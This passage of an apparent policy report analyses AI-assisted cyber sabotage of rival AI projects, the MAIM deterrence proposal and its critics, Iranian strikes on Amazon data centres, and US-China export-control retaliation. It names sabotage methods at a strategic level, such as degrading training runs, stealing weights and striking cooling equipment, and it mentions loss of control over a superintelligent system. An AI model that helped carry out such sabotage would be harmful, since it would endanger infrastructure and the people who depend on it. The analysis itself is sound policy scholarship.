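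These simulations leave out much of what makes sabotage slow. AISI acknowledges that its simulated company network has no active defenders and that models are not penalised for setting off alarms, whereas a real saboteur depends on secrecy. The 32 steps would take a human expert about 20 hours, but the Russian operations took between three and 31 months. Most of that time presumably went into finding a way in, studying the target and preparing the sabotage itself. AI can help with this too, for instance by reading technical manuals or searching software for flaws, but it can't as easily supply facts about a particular plant that only insiders know.

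For that reason, AI seems likely to increase the speed of attacks and the number of targets more than it improves the attacker's control. An attacker could use many copies of a model to probe dozens of suppliers at once, which previously would have required a large staff. But more intrusions mean more chances of discovery, and a model that misreads a network can damage the wrong system. A government that only wanted to cause disruption might accept these risks, but one that wanted to delay a single rival project without revealing itself would have more reason to keep people in charge of each step.

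Defenders can use the same models to find weaknesses before attackers do, as the makers of Firefox did with Claude Mythos Preview. A frontier developer can also search its own systems with its newest model before anyone else has access to it. This favours American companies as long as Chinese models remain behind in hacking, and it also gives Washington a temporary advantage in attacking. The defensive advantage depends on how quickly operators act on what the models find. A software company can often release a fix within days, while a data centre may need to schedule a shutdown before it can safely update its cooling controls.

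## Would the threat of sabotage stop states from racing?

Slow and unreliable sabotage could still matter if the prospect of it made governments more cautious. A government that expected rivals to wreck its most ambitious AI project might never start it. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) builds a strategy on this idea, called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM). Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, an American research organisation. Eric Schmidt is a former chief executive of Google, and Alexandr Wang was running Scale AI, a supplier of training data, when the paper came out. They claim that great powers would already sabotage a rival's bid for AI dominance. They also advise governments to help keep such projects vulnerable to sabotage, though one can reject this advice and still accept their claim about how states behave.

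### Why a rival might not wait

The argument starts with AI systems doing AI research without human help, which the paper calls an "intelligence recursion". In its example, a developer runs 10,000 copies of an AI researcher that works at 100 times human speed. Even if this made progress only ten times faster, a decade of advances would take a year. A country six months behind would then lack advances that used to take five years.

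If the leader kept control of such a system, it might design weapons that made its rivals' nuclear deterrents ineffective, for instance by locating their submarines and mobile launchers or shooting down their missiles. If the leader lost control, the AI could threaten every country. Hendrycks and his co-authors conclude that a rival would consider waiting too dangerous in either case. They use this to argue against a proposal by the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, for a Manhattan Project to build superintelligence. They picture a desert compound full of chips, which satellites could easily spot, and think China would attack it before the project succeeded.

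In *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won’t work*, Wildeford and Delaney of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), an American think tank, doubt that the leader would get so far ahead. They point out that China had stayed only about six months behind, that it could probably steal the leading model, and that nuclear powers could protect enough of their weapons to strike back. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, answer that a short lag becomes a large gap in capability once AI systems do the research. That follows if AI speeds up research enough, but the speed-up is a forecast, and a government would have to believe in it quite firmly before attacking a nuclear-armed rival because of it.

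### From spying to missiles

The paper arranges the possible attacks as a ladder.

| Rung | Examples |
|---|---|
| Espionage | Reading a developer's internal messages, hacking its employees' phones |
| Covert sabotage | Stealing weights, quietly degrading a training run, making chips fail more often |
| Overt sabotage | Open cyberattacks on data centres or their power plants, deleting code |
| Physical attack | Strikes on data centres or their power plants |
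| Broader hostilities | Attacks on many data centres, threats to things unrelated to AI |

Theft of model weights counts as sabotage here, though the label is odd, because the aim is to stop one country from getting far ahead and a stolen copy also does that.

Hendrycks and his co-authors expect attackers to start with the least aggressive measures and escalate only if those fail, and they think physical attacks would probably be unnecessary. They call MAIM the default because they believe attacking a project is much easier than protecting it. Nobody can currently defend an above-ground data centre against hypersonic missiles. Building one deep underground would take three to five times as long and bring the total cost to hundreds of billions of dollars, and it would still be vulnerable to insiders and hackers. States would not need a treaty, only a shared understanding that any rival who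 felt sufficiently threatened could disable the project. Delaney, in *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, notes that Russia may have more reason to attack than China, because it cannot compete in AI.

The paper also proposes ways to stop sabotage from turning into a wider war. Governments would tell one another what would provoke them and how they might respond. They would build large data centres far from cities and improve their cyberattacks so that they would not need to use missiles. Inspectors, possibly AI systems that report only whether a site is breaking the rules, would distinguish dangerous projects from data centres that serve ordinary customers. The paper also suggests off-switches that states control jointly, and tighter checks on smuggling to keep chips from terrorists and small rogue states.

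Their most surprising recommendation is that states agree not to fortify their data centres, which would deliberately leave their most valuable AI projects open to attack. The model is the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972, in which the United States and the Soviet Union limited their missile defences so that each stayed exposed to the other's weapons. The authors do not expect the standoff to last for decades. They hope that fear of sabotage would give states a reason to accept inspections, and that a verifiable agreement would eventually replace the standoff.

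### How it differs from nuclear deterrence

The name MAIM is a deliberate reference to mutual assured destruction (MAD), the standoff in which neither nuclear power attacks because the other could still destroy it in return. Under MAIM, however, states threaten to disable a project before it succeeds rather than to retaliate after an attack. Hendrycks and Khoja compare this to American action against Iran's nuclear programme.

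Strategists call these deterrence by punishment and deterrence by denial. *Refining MAIM* (2025), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), uses the distinction to examine the proposal. MIRI wants to halt the development of frontier AI and has no objection in principle to force. Its co-founder, Eliezer Yudkowsky, wrote in 2023 that countries should agree to ban such development and be willing to bomb a data centre used to break the ban. MIRI objects to MAIM because it believes the proposal would not work as described.

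Wildeford and Delaney list what made nuclear deterrence reliable. A nuclear attack is unmistakable, the victim can see it coming and knows who launched it, and enough weapons would survive to make devastating retaliation almost certain. Both sides know this. Progress in AI has no equivalent of a missile launch, and it may be unclear who carried out a cyberattack.

Hendrycks and Khoja call this the wrong test because MAIM does not depend on retaliation. A state that fears sabotage may hold back even if it would never learn who was responsible. They have a point, but deterrence by denial, where the only threat is that the project will fail, requires failure to be very likely.

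### How likely would failure have to be?

Suppose success is worth V to a state, the attempt costs K, and rivals stop the attempt with probability s. The state succeeds with probability 1 − s, so on average it gains (1 − s)V − K. It holds back only when

(1 − s)V < K

which means that s must be greater than 1 − K/V. With V = 100 and K = 10, sabotage has to work more than 90% of the time. The units don't matter, only the ratio of the prize to the cost.

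| Assumption | Sabotage must succeed more than |
|---|---|
| V = 100, K = 10 | 90% of the time |
| The prize is worth 1,000 instead of 100 | 99% |
| The project would fail half the time without sabotage | 80% |
| Precautions raise the cost from 10 to 30 | 70% |
| Rivals also impose a penalty of 40 on any attempt | 50% |

The second row is awkward for MAIM because "Superintelligence Strategy" describes the prize as control of the world, and the more a state believes this, the more reliable sabotage has to be to deter it. Fear of coming second has the same effect, because a state that expects to be dominated if it holds back has even more to gain from racing. MIRI does allow that leaders who dislike risk might hold back at a lower value of s, since they could lose a huge investment or start a war.

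In practice, s is the chance that a rival dares to attack multiplied by the chance that the attack works. If a government puts these at 80% and 90%, s is 72%. The example also leaves out that the victim may retaliate. A rival that expected retaliation would be less willing to attack, which would lower s further.

The example also assumes that every successful attack stops the state permanently. If sabotage only delayed the state by a year, and success a year later were still worth 80, the state would go ahead even if it were certain of being sabotaged, because 80 is far more than the cost of 10. Delay deters a state only if it destroys most of the value of success, as it might if a rival succeeded first.

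### Could anyone see it coming?

A state has to know roughly how far a rival has got before it can threaten the right project. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025), a commentary by Jason Ross Arnold, argues that the MAIM paper understates how hard this is. Chips and data centres are fairly easy to count, but a new algorithm or a more efficient way of using data may matter as much and be harder to detect. DeepSeek's R1 reportedly surprised senior American officials in January 2025. At least a dozen American developers work on frontier models, some at several sites, and one of them might make a breakthrough and build on it faster than foreign spies could report it.

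Arnold worries that American analysts might see China stockpiling chips for a national cloud service, mistake it for a rush to build superintelligence and trigger an attack. They might also miss a new design altogether. Each side might attack early because it expects the other to do so. Spying for reassurance looks much like spying to steal technology, so monitoring itself could raise tension.

False alarms would be common even with good intelligence. Suppose a rival has a 2% chance of being close to superintelligence in a given year, and analysts would notice 90% of the time but raise a false alarm in 10% of the other years. Only about one alarm in six would then be real. The numbers are invented, but the problem affects any search for something rare.

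Hendrycks and Khoja accept that poor visibility makes conflict more likely, but they blame the race to superintelligence rather than MAIM. They say rivals would be spying on each other and misreading what they saw even if the MAIM paper had never been written. They think agreed inspections would reduce the danger. MIRI finds this circular, because a state is supposed to win inspections by threatening to sabotage dangerous projects, but it needs the inspections to know which projects are dangerous. The state could threaten other targets, such as ordinary data centres, but that would be a much more aggressive policy.

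The reply is fair about spying but less convincing about sabotage, because the paper also tells states to build up their means of attack, and a government with an attack prepared can act more quickly on a false alarm. The confusion over Kimi K3 in July 2026 isn't encouraging either. Experts disagreed for a few days about whether China had almost caught up, even though the model was public and anybody could test it.

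### Where would the line be?

Even with perfect information, a state would need to decide how much progress was too much. Hendrycks proposes a red line at thousands of AI systems doing fully automated AI research. MIRI objects that this line comes very late, perhaps too late for a response. Developers also approach the line gradually, as each new model takes over a little more of the work, so no single step would seem to justify an attack. Wildeford and Delaney make the same objection.

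Drawing the line earlier also has problems. A model that is better at ordinary programming is usually better at AI research too, so a ban on AI research skill would block much of the useful progress. Developers cannot predict exactly what a new model will be able to do, and they often find ways to improve it after training. A foreign government would have to judge all this from a distance. MIRI would rather draw the line at making advanced chips or gathering them in large data centres, which outsiders can see more easily, though it accepts that this would delay some of AI's benefits.

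Hendrycks and Khoja say that in most projections, automated research takes months or years to produce superintelligence, which gives rivals enough time to act. They also say that deterrence doesn't need exact red lines. American generals have indicated that a sufficiently destructive cyberattack on critical infrastructure could bring a nuclear response. Nobody has said exactly how destructive, yet no rival has taken down the American power grid. Delaney adds that NATO has not defined exactly when it would shoot down a Russian aircraft, but Russia would probably be bolder if it knew that NATO never would.

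These examples show that a vague threat can deter. But both sides can recognise a blackout or an incursion, even if they don't know what the response will be. If AI systems do 40% of a company's research this year and 50% next year, there may be no such recognisable event. The company's own managers might disagree about whether the research was fully automated, and Beijing or Washington would have less evidence than they do.

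### Would sabotage buy enough time?

MIRI doubts that attacks on a rival's AI project would do more than slow it, partly because developers can return to saved copies of a model. Its essay also draws on two tabletop exercises in which players acted out a race to superintelligence. The American and Chinese sides commonly sabotaged each other in secret, and both continued at a slower pace. The writer had never seen sabotage halt development, even in games that allowed physical strikes. He calls this a limited sample, and the results reflect what players and organisers thought would happen.

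Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr make a related objection in *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage* (2025), a RAND commentary that Hendrycks and Khoja quote. A state that gives in to the threat loses its AI programme, which is about the most it could lose by defying the threat, so it might as well try. In the example above, too, a state whose attempt fails loses only the 10 it spent. To change that, rivals would have to threaten something beyond the project, and MIRI warns that this would bring a much higher risk of uncontrolled escalation.

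In response, Hendrycks and Khoja say that MAIM would be useful even if it did not prevent superintelligence. Threats tied to the riskiest methods would push a developer towards safer ones. The developer would also have to spend some of its money on protection instead of research. If it ignored repeated warnings, its rivals would at least know its intentions and could plan accordingly. This is reasonable, but the original paper made a stronger claim: that a state seeking an AI monopoly must assume competitors will disable its project before it nears completion.

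### Iran's strikes on Amazon's data centres

Until 2026 the argument about physical attacks was hypothetical. On 1 March that year, after American and Israeli attacks on Iran, Iranian drones damaged three Amazon data centres in the Gulf. Tom's Hardware's *Iranian drone strikes hit three AWS data centers in the UAE* reports that two sites in the United Arab Emirates took direct hits and a nearby explosion damaged a third in Bahrain. According to the article, the Uptime Institute, which assesses data centres, called this the first confirmed military attack on a cloud provider of that size.

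Amazon groups its data centres into zones so that customers who use several can keep working if one fails. The strikes knocked out two of the three zones in the Emirates. Drone activity disrupted Amazon's operations in Bahrain again later in March, according to The National (2026), and Amazon lost a second zone there in April. At the end of April, it expected repairs to take several months (Arab News' *Amazon says restoring damaged Middle East cloud operations to take months*). In September, it stopped trying to restore access to the Bahrain facilities and one zone in the Emirates, and said that the damage exceeded what its services were designed to withstand (The Times of Israel's *Amazon’s AWS unable to restore access at some Mideast data centers*). Markovic (2026) reports in *Iranian strikes on AWS facilities left customer data beyond recovery in Bahrain* that some customers lost data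 permanently.

Iran's attacks are good evidence for the narrow claim that a physical attack can put a data centre out of action for a long time. Some of the damage had lasted more than six months by September, and Iran did not need hypersonic missiles to cause it. An attacker may not have to hit the computers. Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment, quoted in *Iran’s attacks on Amazon data centers in UAE, Bahrain* (Kahn, 2026), said that destroying some of the cooling equipment can take a whole site offline.

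But losing the sites did not stop most of the work. After the first strike, Amazon had told customers in Bahrain to move their work elsewhere, and most had done so before the second zone failed. A frontier training run would be harder to move than a bank's website, because it needs thousands of closely connected chips. A developer with spare chips abroad and a copy of its model could still resume there, as the bank did.

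The strikes are weaker evidence about whether a state would carry out a MAIM threat. Iran was already under attack, so it had less to lose than a country at peace, and it hit sites in small neighbouring states, not on American soil. It also does not seem to have been trying to stop an AI project. Iran's Fars News Agency said that Iran targeted the Bahrain site because of its suspected role in supporting enemy military and intelligence work. The American armed forces use Amazon's cloud, including to run Claude for some intelligence tasks. Amazon would not comment on the Iranian claim, and nobody has established publicly whether the strikes affected military computing.

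The next threat comes closer to a test of deterrence. In April Iran's armed forces named Stargate UAE, a $30 billion computing cluster under construction in Abu Dhabi, as another possible target and released a video that they said showed its location. This was an explicit threat from a state that had just hit similar buildings, but the Emirates did not cancel the project. According to The Straits Times' *UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say* (2026), officials are instead revising the plan for the 5-gigawatt campus of which Stargate is the first phase.

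NDTV Profit's *UAE Rethinks Blueprint For US-Backed AI Hub Amid Iran Attack Fears* gives more detail from the same Reuters report. The campus would probably become a network of data centres across the country. Officials are considering missile and drone interceptors, jamming equipment, blast-resistant concrete, and extra backup power and cooling. The most sensitive facilities might go underground or inside mountains. The first phase is still going ahead, and G42, the Emirati company in charge, says work is progressing as planned.

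Iran's threat to Stargate is an imperfect test of MAIM, because the Emirates are not seeking world domination and Iran did not offer to leave the site alone if they built something less powerful. But the response to a credible threat of attack was to spread out and fortify, which the MAIM paper advises against. The site is also reportedly near an air base that hosts American troops, whereas Delaney suggests that data centres should be kept away from critical military infrastructure if MAIM is to work.

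### Can a project hide or dig in?

A superpower could do more to protect itself than the Emirates can. Wildeford and Delaney suggest that it might hide data centres underground, train one model across several sites, or rebuild what it lost. It could also run several projects. If an attacker had a 90% chance of disabling each of five projects, and the chances were independent, there would be a 41% chance that at least one survived. Delaney mentions that an attacker could get around this with a nuclear explosion high in the atmosphere, which would damage electronics across a continent. Most governments would treat that as more than an attempt to slow down AI research.

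Hendrycks and Khoja reply that protection takes years and uses up money that a competitive developer needs for research. In the example, if the precautions don't work, they raise the cost of the attempt from 10 to 30 and make it easier to deter. But if they cut the success rate of sabotage from 90% to 60%, the attempt gains 10 on average instead of breaking even, so the state should pay for them.

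They also say that a rival who fortified its projects despite repeated warnings would confirm its hostile intentions. The strikes in the Gulf have made that harder to argue, because any company building a large data centre within range of an enemy's drones now has a commercial reason to want thick concrete and air defences. RAND researchers have since gone further and recommended resilience as a source of stability. Frelinger and Mueller (2026) do so in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, and Mazarr combines resilience with mutual restraint in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*.

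### Would anyone believe the threat?

A government that threatens to sabotage a nuclear power's AI project has to seem willing to accept the consequences. Wildeford and Delaney doubt that China would. They cite the 2018 Nuclear Posture Review, in which the United States said it might answer a sufficiently damaging cyberattack with nuclear weapons. Chinese leaders might prefer the risk of American dominance to the risk of nuclear war, and Washington could make them more reluctant to attack by promising massive retaliation in advance. Washington might also mistake a real warning for a bluff because, as Delaney notes, China has issued many "final warnings" that were followed by little action.

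Hendrycks and Khoja use the same American threat as an example of successful deterrence when they argue that red lines can be vague. But if the fear of nuclear retaliation keeps China from attacking the American power grid, it should also discourage China from attacking the power plants that supply American data centres, which would make the threat of sabotage less credible.

They argue that a state whose threats seem unbelievable at first can begin with minor sabotage and increase it, which shows that it is serious and gives the other side time to back down. This argument fits badly with their claim that MAIM works even if nobody can tell who is responsible. A victim can learn from an anonymous attack that its project is vulnerable, but not what the attacker wants or whom to negotiate with. To make its demands known, the attacker has to reveal itself, and then it faces the retaliation that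 secrecy was supposed to avoid.

The threat of sabotage may also seem illegitimate, because most governments regard training an AI model as normal business and bombing a data centre as an act of war. The RAND commentary called the threat "unilateral and coercive". Hendrycks and Khoja say that description better fits the pursuit of total dominance, and that threatening to stop that pursuit is self-defence. They expect opinion to change as officials understand the danger, and note that mutual assured destruction would have sounded absurd in 1930. Opinion may well change, but until it does, a government that attacked first would have to persuade its allies, and perhaps its own generals, that a company's research programme was an imminent threat to the nation.

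Delaney estimates the probability of MAIM in three steps. He gives a 70% chance that China would expect to lose nearly all its power if the United States alone built superintelligence. If so, he thinks it 60% likely that China would use sabotage to delay American AI by at least six months. Given both, he puts a 60% chance on the United States backing down rather than risking a world war. The product is about 25%. The three inputs are one analyst's guesses, and lowering each by ten percentage points would reduce the result to 15%. Even at 25%, MAIM is a possibility that governments should plan for, but it falls short of the default that its proponents describe. Delaney adds that a standoff might not last, because without reliable inspections each side would have reason to suspect the other of a secret project and to start its own first.

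## How have the targets of these measures answered?

China has answered the chip controls by restricting mineral exports, investigating American chip companies and keeping its own companies from buying many of Nvidia's chips. As far as anyone knows, it has not responded with sabotage.

| Date | Step before it | China's move | Measured effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2023 | First broad chip controls, October 2022 | Barred operators of critical infrastructure from buying memory from Micron, an American company | Micron reportedly decided in 2025 to stop selling server memory to Chinese data centres |
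| August 2023 | Dutch and Japanese limits on chipmaking tools, under American pressure | Licences for gallium and germanium | Higher prices, little change in American gallium use |
| December 2024 | American controls on memory and tools, one day earlier | Ban on gallium, germanium and antimony for the United States | Higher prices again |
| April 2025 | Trump's worldwide tariffs, two days earlier | Licences for seven rare earths and their magnets | Car plants stopped, and Washington cut its tariffs |
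| From August 2025 | Washington reopened sales of the H20, then the H200 | Told companies not to buy them | Very low H20 sales, delayed H200 sales |
| October 2025 | Entity List extended to subsidiaries; Dutch intervention at Nexperia | Wider rare-earth controls; ban on exports from Nexperia's Chinese operations | Carmakers cut output, and Washington suspended its rule |
| August 2026 | Restrictions on Chinese companies | Controls on drones, a security review of imported printers | Not yet known |
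| November 2026 | Rule on renting chips abroad | Threat of countermeasures | None announced by early December |

The August 2026 package also put six American organisations on a countermeasure list, according to China Daily's *China hits back at US with countermeasures* (2026).

### Gallium and germanium

Gallium goes into certain radio and radar chips, and germanium into fibre optics and infrared lenses. China makes about 99% of the world's primary low-purity gallium and about 60% of its germanium. In November 2024 the US Geological Survey estimated that a total Chinese ban on exports of both metals could cost the American economy $3.4 billion (USGS 2024), about 0.01% of its annual output.

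Two weeks later China imposed the ban, but only on the United States. Project Blue's *What will be the impact of gallium and germanium export bans* (2024) calls it symbolic, because Chinese germanium had already stopped going directly to American buyers under the 2023 licensing rules. Sales to Germany and Belgium had largely recovered.

*Sand Slipping Through Fingers*, a study by the Takshashila Institution, an Indian think tank, compares American consumption, supply sources and prices before and after the controls. International retail prices for high-purity gallium and germanium rose sharply, in some cases by more than 200%. American gallium consumption dipped in 2023 but otherwise rose slightly each year. American companies bought more gallium metal and made more of their own wafers.

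The study concludes that China failed to gain lasting leverage. This conclusion is well supported for gallium but less so for germanium, because the US doesn't publish annual figures for germanium consumption. Imports of germanium metal in 2025 were only a third of the previous year's, and the study's explanation that stockpiles and recycling filled the gap is an inference.

The study's evidence on new suppliers is also weaker than it looks. According to the study, Japan, Germany and Canada replaced China as suppliers of gallium to the US. But if China makes 99% of the raw metal, Japanese and German refiners must get most of theirs from China or from scrap. The US had changed who it bought from more than where the metal came from, and its supply still depended on China selling to those countries.

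### Why did rare earths give China more leverage?

Rare earths are 17 metals, several of which are used to make strong permanent magnets for car motors, disk drives, missiles and chipmaking machines. In April 2025 China began to require licences for exports of seven of them, and of magnets containing them, to every country. At first it issued few licences to anyone, so American buyers could not simply turn to Germany or Japan as they had for gallium. In May, China's magnet exports were 74% lower than a year earlier. Ford stopped a Chicago plant for a week, Suzuki suspended production of its Swift car, and some European parts makers shut down production lines.

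China controls 91% of rare-earth refining and 94% of magnet production, according to Freedom Bunker. Other countries have ore but few plants that can separate the metals in it. The metals are so chemically similar that separating them takes a long series of chemical baths, which produces toxic waste. A heat-resistant magnet may need only a few dollars' worth of dysprosium or terbium, but without the magnet a carmaker can't finish a car worth tens of thousands of dollars.

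New rare-earth plants take years to build. In July 2025 the Pentagon agreed to buy a $400 million stake in MP Materials, which runs the main American rare-earth mine, and the company planned to start commissioning a large new magnet factory in 2028. Trump said in November 2026 that the US would catch up with China within ten months. Freedom Bunker calls this overly optimistic and reports that China is expected to stay dominant until at least 2030.

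China introduced its April controls in response to tariffs and its next round in response to an American export control. On 29 September 2025 BIS extended the Entity List to companies at least half owned by listed ones. This "Affiliates Rule" partly closed the gap that let a listed company trade through a new subsidiary. Ten days later China added five more rare earths to its control list and claimed power over some foreign-made products, such as magnets, if Chinese rare earths made up as little as 0.1% of their value. This claim resembled the American controls on foreign-made goods that Beijing had long condemned as "long-arm jurisdiction". China also planned to review, case by case, exports of rare earths meant for making advanced chips or for AI with potential military uses.

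Trump threatened an extra 100% tariff. On 30 October he met Xi Jinping in Busan, South Korea, and they agreed on a truce. China suspended the October controls for a year. The United States lowered some tariffs and suspended the six-week-old Affiliates Rule, also for a year. In November China suspended its export ban on gallium, germanium and antimony.

China kept its April licence requirements in place. Despite the truce, Chinese rare-earth exports to the US were still about 75% below pre-control levels, according to a Center for Strategic and International Studies figure cited in a CNN report that HeadTopics reposted in Japanese. The figure presumably excludes magnets inside motors made in other countries, so the real shortage may be smaller. But China evidently did not return to free trade in exchange for the American concessions.

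### Nexperia and the inquiries into American companies

Nexperia, a Dutch company, makes cheap, simple chips that carmakers use in large numbers. Its Chinese owner, Wingtech, had been on the Entity List since December 2024, so the Affiliates Rule would have cut Nexperia off from American technology too. Dutch court papers show that American officials had warned the Netherlands in June 2025 that Nexperia's Chinese chief executive would probably have to leave if the company wanted an exemption. The day after the rule appeared, the Dutch government took powers to block Nexperia's decisions, citing poor management and a risk that its technology would leave Europe. A court then suspended the chief executive.

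On 4 October China banned exports from Nexperia's Chinese operations, which packaged about 70% of the company's chips. Within weeks, Honda stopped a plant in Mexico and cut output elsewhere in North America. After the Busan meeting China began to grant exemptions, and in November the Dutch government suspended its order. The dispute between Nexperia's Dutch and Chinese managers continued.

Nexperia's chips have nothing to do with frontier AI. The Dutch government suffered much of the harm from an American rule it had not written, and European and Japanese carmakers suffered the rest. This helps explain the Dutch hostility to the MATCH Act, which would again extend American controls over Dutch companies.

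China's inquiries have put pressure on particular American companies. In December 2024 it opened an antitrust case against Nvidia over its 2020 purchase of the networking company Mellanox. In September 2025 it began inquiries into American analogue chips and American chip policy. Two days later, while American and Chinese negotiators were meeting in Madrid, it announced a preliminary finding against Nvidia. It opened an inquiry into Qualcomm in October. According to the White House, China agreed at Busan to end its investigations of American chip companies. Beijing may have had legal grounds for some of them, but the timing suggests that it also wanted something to concede in negotiations.

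### Why did Beijing refuse chips that it could have had?

China limited purchases of Nvidia's chips after the United States loosened its export controls. In July 2025 the US government said it would again license sales of the H20 to China. In August Chinese officials discouraged companies from buying it, reportedly after Commerce Secretary Lutnick offended Chinese leaders by saying it was only Nvidia's fourth-best chip. In September China's internet regulator told large companies to stop ordering another Nvidia chip designed for China. Nvidia sold only about $50 million worth of H20s in the quarter to October 2025.

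China responded to the H200 in much the same way. *Where Are They Now* (Kumar and Sahu, 2026) describes a January 2026 directive to block imports and official advice to buy the chip only when necessary. On 22 April, Lutnick said that Nvidia had still sold no H200s to China because Beijing had "not let them buy the chips".

Lutnick had a reason to say this, since critics accused his department of letting China have too much, but reports from China support him on Beijing's role. However, his statement is out of date. According to CNA, The Information reported in July that officials would let companies buy a limited number of chips for training, possibly fewer than 200,000 in all. Nvidia then reported $2.4 billion of licensed sales for the quarter to October, and at least some of the chips reached the mainland.

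China's government kept out H200 chips that were waiting in Hong Kong, which helped raise prices for Chinese companies. By the end of October 2026, a seller in mainland China was asking more than 6 million yuan (about $900,000) for a server with eight H200s, about three times the price a year before. American controls and rising demand explain part of the increase. The decision to keep the chips out shows that the government was not only trying to get as much computing power as possible.

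Beijing wants some American chips for training and a protected market for Chinese ones, and these aims conflict. It seems to have settled on letting in enough H200s to help the leading developers without letting them become dependent on American chips again. When Nvidia stopped its shipments in November, some Chinese analysts saw it as useful pressure. Ma Jihua, quoted in Global Times' *US signals tighter chip curbs as China advances domestic alternatives* (2026), said that companies planning to run models on H200s would have to revise their plans, and that a long halt could speed up the move to domestic chips.

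### Have export controls become bargaining chips?

The American government has traded some of its controls for concessions, although it justifies them on grounds of national security, which in principle should rule out such trades. In May 2025, while China was holding back magnets, Washington restricted sales of chip-design software to China. It lifted the restriction in July, after the two governments had agreed in London that magnet shipments would resume. That month Lutnick linked the H20's return to the magnet deal, and Scott Bessent, the treasury secretary, called the H20 a "negotiating chip". The exchange at Busan was even more direct, as Washington suspended the Affiliates Rule in return for China's suspension of an export control of its own.

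Trump said after meeting Xi in Busan that they had discussed chips but not Nvidia's Blackwell generation. Six weeks later he allowed sales of the H200 to China and said that Xi had responded positively. Beijing then blocked the chip, so the concession achieved little. The Financial Times had reported in August 2025 that Chinese officials wanted the United States to ease its control on high-bandwidth memory (HBM). Easing it would have helped Huawei more than Nvidia, but Washington kept the control in place.

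Trump and Xi met three more times in 2026, in Beijing in May, in Washington in September and in Shenzhen in November. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* reports that the first two meetings produced new bodies for trade and investment, a framework for $30 billion of tariff cuts and better communication about AI risks. The leaders also extended the truce to 10 January 2027. The public results included no change to the chip controls.

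The Shenzhen meeting took place on 19 November, three days after BIS published its rule on renting chips abroad. Asked about divisions in his administration over how hard to press Beijing, Trump told reporters, "I do not think you want to insult China just before you get there", according to HeadTopics' *Trump and Xi Show Warmth at APEC*. He also told Fox News that the United States might sell Blackwells to China in two or three years, once better chips had replaced them. Neither his opening remarks at the meeting nor China's summary of it mentioned AI chips, though the summary quoted Xi as saying that the two sides should manage the disagreements they could not yet resolve and keep them from escalating.

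China responded to the rule more mildly than it had threatened to. On 17 November its Commerce Ministry said it would take countermeasures "should the US side insist on going its own way" (Global Times' *China strongly opposes US restrictions on remote access to advanced semiconductors* (2026)). The rule took effect two days later. On 24 November, instead of retaliating, China extended the suspension of its ban on gallium, germanium and antimony. The suspension had been due to end three days later. According to The Straits Times' *China extends pause on US minerals ban to maintain truce* (2026), the extension came hours after Trump helped Jensen Huang, the best-known opponent of the chip controls, return as Nvidia's chief executive. Nobody has shown that the two decisions were connected.

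The extension runs only to 27 January 2027. Bonnie Glaser of the German Marshall Fund, an American think tank, told VOA that it ends at roughly the same time as the tariff deal and does not dismantle China's controls. Exporters still need licences, and a separate ban on sales to American military users remains. Beijing can still reinstate the wider ban within weeks if the truce collapses.

China had good reasons to wait before restoring its rare-earth controls. Alicia Garcia Herrero, an economist at the investment bank Natixis, told NDTV that China needed to stop the "spiral of additional export controls" and that Trump was Xi's best option for doing so. Restoring them would have ended the truce and strengthened the case of Trump's more hawkish officials. China also loses some of its leverage each time it cuts off supplies, because buyers pay for new mines and refineries.

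Washington has made concessions on older chips, design software and who counts as a listed company, but it has kept its controls on Blackwells, HBM and the best chipmaking machines. The November rule shows that a friendly summit doesn't necessarily prevent a new control. Still, once a government has suspended one control in exchange for minerals, the other side has a reason to collect more things to trade. Jyh-An Lee, a law professor at the Chinese University of Hong Kong, sees the same incentive in Washington. In the CNN report, he says the United States has been looking for more bargaining assets and that chips may be the most valuable one it has left.

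### How China explains the dispute

The Chinese government denies that the controls have much to do with security. The Foreign Ministry called the November rule "typical economic coercion" and accused Washington of interfering in China's trade with other countries and suppressing its high-tech industries (Xinhua's *U.S. chip export restrictions "typical economic coercion"* (2026)). On 1 December the Commerce Ministry listed what it saw as American breaches of the Busan understanding. According to Global Times' *China firmly opposes US 'business risk advisory'* (2026), the list included more than 20 measures by the Federal Communications Commission, the American telecoms regulator, as well as the rule on renting chips and sanctions on Chinese AI start-ups accused of stealing trade secrets.

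The ministry's account of the sequence has some merit, since the United States kept adding restrictions during the truce. China also added restrictions, with drone controls in August and new robot controls in November. The ministry described its recent laws as defensive and aimed at no particular country, but that description is hard to apply to the 2024 mineral ban, which named the United States.

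Chinese scholars quoted in the press mostly support this account and add to it. Chen Hong of East China Normal University told Global Times that the November rule was hasty and owed much to domestic pressure and rivalry between American departments. The Commerce Department's unusual note attributing the rule to the Treasury and the National Security Council is consistent with his view. Zhu Feng of Nanjing University called the Shenzhen meeting the friendliest of the year, but told NDTV it would not change America's basic choice to compete with China.

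Zhou Mi, who works at a research institute under China's Commerce Ministry, called the extended pause on the mineral ban a sign of goodwill. He also said the mineral controls mainly serve China's own security and development (Global Times' *China extends suspension of dual-use item export control on strategic metals* (2026)). If so, Washington could not expect China to lift them entirely in return for looser US chip rules. Global Times is a state newspaper that seldom prints criticism of Beijing's policy, so the experts it quotes are better evidence of which arguments are acceptable in public than of what Chinese scholars think.

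Even so, some of them concede that the controls have an effect. Xiang Ligang, a telecoms analyst, told the paper that the gap between the best American and Chinese models "could persist for quite some time" because large training clusters are so expensive. He thought China could match or outdo the United States at making useful AI cheap and widely available, which is close to Jeffrey Ding's view of what the contest is about.

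### Which moves were retaliation?

China's mineral ban of December 2024 is the clearest case of retaliation. It came a day after new American controls, it applied only to the United States, and China suspended it when the two sides reached a truce. The wider rare-earth controls of October 2025 also look like retaliation, since they came within ten days of the Affiliates Rule, but Chinese officials could hardly have drafted such detailed rules that quickly. They had probably prepared the rules earlier and waited for an occasion to use them.

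China's April licensing requirements for rare earths are partly retaliation and partly longer-term policy. Tariffs prompted them, but China kept them after Washington cut the tariffs. Licensing lets Beijing see who uses its rare earths and refuse foreign arms makers, whatever American policy is at the time. China had been building the legal basis for such a system since its 2020 export control law.

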